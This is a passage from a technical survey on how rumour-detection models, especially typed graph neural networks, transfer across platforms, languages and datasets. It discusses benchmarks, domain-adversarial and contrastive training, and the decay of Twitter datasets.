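The gain depends heavily on one change to the training data. Many PHEME rumours labelled "unverified" could be checked using articles that were already online, and only about a third kept the label when two annotators reviewed them. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues kept the original labels but gave these rumours deliberately unhelpful evidence, to teach the classifier to associate poor evidence with "unverified". On PHEME itself, this raised macro-F1 from 0.37 to 0.49. COVID-RV may also suit a search engine unusually well, because its claims were prominent enough for Wikipedia to list them. A search would return little for a rumour that nobody has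 written about yet.

### What has to change for a detector to fail

Moving a detector from one dataset to another changes the topic, period and sources of the posts all at once. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) separates these changes using misinfo-general, a benchmark of 4.2 million news articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022. Each article is labelled according to whether the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check had classified its publisher as reliable. The study trained a text classifier on one part of the collection and tested it on another, chosen to differ in one respect. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing, on familiar and unfamiliar articles.

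| What was new in the test articles | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| The year | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The pandemic did not reduce the detectors' performance here, although it reduced it severely on COVID-RV. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest this is because established publishers wrote about COVID-19 much as they did about other topics. Performance fell most when the training data left out an entire political side.

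The benchmark covers articles, not posts, and contains no social graph, so its results apply to graph detectors only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a change of sources harms detectors more than a change of topic, and moving to a new platform changes nearly all the sources. The benchmark is also a rough measure because it labels articles by publisher, and unreliable outlets publish many accurate articles. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.25 without training on the task, but current language models are far stronger.

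### Relations that change meaning

A typed network depends on its relations in a way that a text classifier does not. It learns one weight matrix for reposts, another for comments and another for follows, and each matrix reflects what that action meant on the platform where it was trained. The same word often describes different actions elsewhere:

| Platform | Passing a message on | Following | Comments |
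|---|---|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | A repost adds no text; a quotation does | Links between individual users | Reply trees |
| Weibo | A repost can carry the user's own remarks and those of earlier reposters | Links between individual users | Comments, plus remarks inside reposts |
| Reddit | Users mostly submit the same link separately | People mostly join forums | Long comment trees |
| Telegram | Users forward messages between channels and chats | People subscribe to channels, which do not publish their subscriber lists | Only where the channel's owner allows them |

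If a relation is missing, its term drops out of the update formula. In the worked example, message A scored 0.60 and message B 0.45, because A had the more suspicious comments. On a platform without comments, A would score 0.12 and B 0.20, so the order would reverse. A threshold of 0.5 that worked on the first platform would flag neither message on the second.

A relation that exists on the new platform but means something different there is harder to spot. Suppose the comment weight of 0.9 was learned on a platform where strangers question doubtful posts. In a Telegram channel, most commenters are subscribers who chose to follow it and may well agree with its posts. A post might then get few comments expressing doubt because its audience is loyal, but the network would count this in the post's favour.

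When a platform lacks a relation that a detector uses, researchers may have to build a substitute. Huang, Bartel and Palowitch (2021), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks for Rumor Detection in Online Forums*, note that most forums do not record who follows whom and have no repost cascades. They therefore built a user graph from replies, weighting the edge between two users by the number of times they had replied to each other anywhere on Reddit. An untyped GCN summarised the users who discussed each post, and a recurrent network processed separate posts of the same link in chronological order.

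The team tested this on 7,352 links, half of them listed on fact-checking sites. The most accurate version reached 71%, against 70% for a simple classifier that used only the posters' positions in the user graph. The full network, with reply graphs for each post, had the highest F1 at 0.77 but only 66% accuracy. Those two figures cannot both come from a test set that is half rumours, so the F1 scores should be read with some caution. The replacement graph does provide some information about which links are rumours. The team trained and tested only on Reddit, so nobody knows whether weights learned from Twitter's follow relationships would work on this graph.

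User features have the same problem. The typical user vector records whether the account is verified. On Twitter, a verified badge used to mean that the company had confirmed the account's identity, but since late 2022 users have been able to buy one, so the feature's meaning changed even within one platform. Reddit profiles prominently show karma, a score based on votes, which has no counterpart on Weibo. Detectors that learn a separate vector for each user, as GLAN does, cannot transfer to a new platform because it has none of the same accounts. *RumorGuard* also notes that profile data is often incomplete or unavailable for privacy reasons, which limits detectors built on it.

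Verhoeven, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models*, tested graph detectors on entirely new graphs. They trained on GossipCop, then transferred the detectors to a collection of COVID-19 news and one of hate speech. They chose an untyped attention network because attention over typed relations, although it improves accuracy, needs the same set of relations in every dataset. They started every user with a vector of zeros, which removed differences in user profiles between datasets. However, a user–document link still means that the user retweeted the article in the two news datasets, but that the user wrote the tweet in the hate-speech data.

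Standard training did not generalise to the new graphs, and a good score on the training graph did not predict a good score elsewhere. Meta-learning, which trains starting weights to adapt after a few labelled examples, did better. During training, the team gave the network small neighbourhoods with four labelled documents per class, to imitate a moderator who has seen only the beginning of a story. All three datasets come from Twitter, and the team concluded that no existing collection allowed a true test on a different graph of malicious content.

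Basis decomposition may offer a compromise between separate matrices for every relation and none. Each relation's matrix is a weighted sum of a few shared matrices, so a new platform's relation would need only its mixing coefficients, two per layer in the earlier example instead of 98,304 weights. A few dozen labelled messages might be enough to fit them. This approach appears to be untested in published work on rumour detection.

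### Between Twitter and Weibo

Recent papers rarely test a detector on a second platform. *RAGAT-Mind* (2025), whose detector is built on a graph of words that occur close together, uses only Weibo data and leaves other Chinese platforms to future work. Cui and Jia use both Weibo and Twitter data, but pair each labelled dataset with unlabelled posts from the same platform.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested transfer across platform, language and topic at the same time in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts for Low-Resource Domains via Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. They transferred detectors from 1,154 older Twitter threads to 399 Weibo threads about COVID-19, and from 4,649 older Weibo threads to 400 Twitter threads about COVID-19. In each case they also trained on about 80 labelled threads from the new dataset and tested on the rest.

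Their detector, ACLR, first turns every post into a vector with XLM-R, a language model trained on many languages, so that similar posts in English and Chinese get similar vectors. An untyped Bi-GCN then runs over the reply tree. The new part is a contrastive loss that pulls each thread $i$ from the new dataset towards the older threads with the same label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(o_i,o_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(o_i,o_k)/\tau)}$$

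Here $o_i$ is the vector of the new thread, $S_i$ is the set of older threads with the same label, $k$ runs over all older threads in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. If a new rumour has a similarity of 0.6 to an old rumour and 0.5 to an old non-rumour, the loss is 0.31. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The method is called "adversarial" because it also applies the same kind of adversarial training as *HAT4RD* to each new thread's vector.

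### Domain-adversarial training

Lin and colleagues compared ACLR with an older and more general method, the domain-adversarial network that Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016. It has three parts. An encoder $f$ turns a thread into a vector, a classifier $c$ predicts the label from that vector, and a second classifier $d$ tries to tell which platform the thread came from:

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{d}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(f,c)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}(f,d)$$

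The platform classifier $d$ learns to identify the platform from the vectors, while the encoder learns to prevent this and still keep the information that $c$ uses. If training succeeds, the vectors contain nothing specific to either platform, so a label classifier trained on the first platform should work on the second.

The method needs threads from the new platform, collected in the same form as the old ones, but it does not need labels for them, so it suits a platform with plenty of posts and no fact-checkers. In a typed graph, threads from both platforms would need to have the same relations. If only one platform has follow links, their presence reveals which platform a thread came from, and the easiest way for the encoder to remove this signal is to ignore follow links. The detector would then use only what the two platforms share.

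Different base rates are a more serious problem. Suppose half the training threads are rumours, as in Weibo16, but only 1% of the posts on the new platform are. If the vectors from the two platforms have the same distribution, the classifier must flag the same share of both. A detector that flags half the training threads would then flag 50 of every 100 new posts, at least 49 of them wrongly. Designers can reduce the problem by sampling the new posts so that the proportions match, but they need some labels to know the proportions.

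| Training | Weibo, accuracy | Weibo, macro-F1 | Twitter, accuracy | Twitter, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "rumour") | 63% | 0.39 | 63% | 0.39 |
| Bi-GCN, new dataset only | 56.9% | 0.51 | 61.6% | 0.42 |
| Bi-GCN, old dataset only | 57.8% | 0.46 | 61.1% | 0.43 |
| Bi-GCN, old dataset, then new | 69.3% | 0.47 | 61.7% | 0.47 |
| Bi-GCN, domain-adversarial | 62.9% | 0.56 | 61.8% | 0.51 |
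| ACLR without the added changes | 84.4% | 0.80 | 71.9% | 0.62 |
| ACLR | 87.3% | 0.86 | 76.5% | 0.69 |

A Bi-GCN trained without data from the new platform is less accurate than labelling every thread a rumour. Domain-adversarial training improves macro-F1 but leaves accuracy at about the level of that trivial baseline. ACLR does far better, and most of its gain comes from the contrastive loss. The paper's headline comparison somewhat overstates ACLR's advantage, because the plain Bi-GCN was trained only on the 80 new threads. A fairer baseline, trained on both datasets, is still 15 to 18 points less accurate than ACLR.

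Lin and colleagues then replaced the older training data with older threads from the same platform as the test data. On Weibo, training on older Weibo threads gave a macro-F1 of 0.86, the same as training on Twitter threads. On Twitter, training on older Twitter threads gave 0.62, while Weibo threads gave 0.69. The Weibo collection is four times larger, which may explain why it gave the better score on Twitter, but not why Twitter threads did as well as Weibo threads on Weibo. So with about 80 labelled threads from the new dataset, changing platform and language did little extra harm to a detector that uses only text and reply trees.

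This is the most encouraging evidence on transfer between platforms, but it comes from two test sets of 400 threads. The 80 labelled threads also come from the same collections as the test threads, so the detector may have learned peculiarities of those collections. Gong and colleagues' detector, described in the previous section, made the same transfer without labels from the new platform, but neither detector used user nodes or typed links. No published experiment appears to change the platform while keeping the language and events the same, which would be necessary to measure the effect of the platform alone.

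### Languages

If a detector takes word counts as inputs, as the original Bi-GCN does, almost every input is zero in a new language. Multilingual encoders solve that problem, and replies help because people express doubt in similar ways across languages. Lin and colleagues give examples of English replies that call a rumour "fake" or a "joke" or say that a claimed symptom is wrong, and they report similar patterns in Chinese replies on Weibo.

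Multilingual models do not work equally well in every language, however. In *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification*, Li (2026) built a test collection in nine languages for the related task of deciding whether a reply supports, denies, queries or merely comments on a rumour. She found that performance was inconsistent across the languages, and that existing stance classifiers needed adapting to rumours from Ireland, even though these were still in English and only the setting differed. With large language models, even naming a label "agree" rather than "support" affected the results.

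These findings matter for typed graphs that record stance, such as FANG's. If the stance classifier is less reliable in Portuguese than in English, it will label some supporting links in the Portuguese graph "denies", and the model will apply the matrix for that relation to the wrong neighbours.

### Data that nobody can collect again

Researchers need the same threads to repeat a transfer test, but platforms restrict both collecting and sharing them. Twitter datasets usually contain only tweet IDs, which each team must use to download the tweets again. Tweets that have been deleted or whose accounts have closed are no longer available, and false posts disappear faster than accurate ones. When Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the COVID-19 news dataset CoAID this way, it shrank substantially, losing mostly fake news, and only 947 articles remained, about 50 of them fake.

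Older benchmarks also shrink. Twitter15 had 1,490 threads in 2017, but Kochkina and colleagues list 1,374, probably in part because some tweets were no longer available. Two teams that report scores on "Twitter15" may therefore have used different threads. Under COVID-RV's terms, anyone who uses the dataset must also not reveal the identity of people who have since deleted or protected their accounts.

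Verhoeven's and Lin's teams both relied on Twitter's academic interface, which gave researchers free access to old tweets until Twitter closed it in 2023. To extend either experiment to posts from 2026, a team would have to pay for the data or find another platform.

Typed graphs lose the most data when tweets have to be downloaded again, because each relation needs its own requests. One request may return a tweet's text, but its replies, its reposters and each reposter's followers all need more, and every missing account removes links from every message it interacted with. MuMiN, the one public collection with many relations, also distributes its tweets as IDs that researchers must look up. Researchers could avoid this by sharing finished graphs, with vectors in place of names and text. Others could then rerun a detector exactly, but they could not add a relation that the first team had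 left out, which a test on a new platform would often require.
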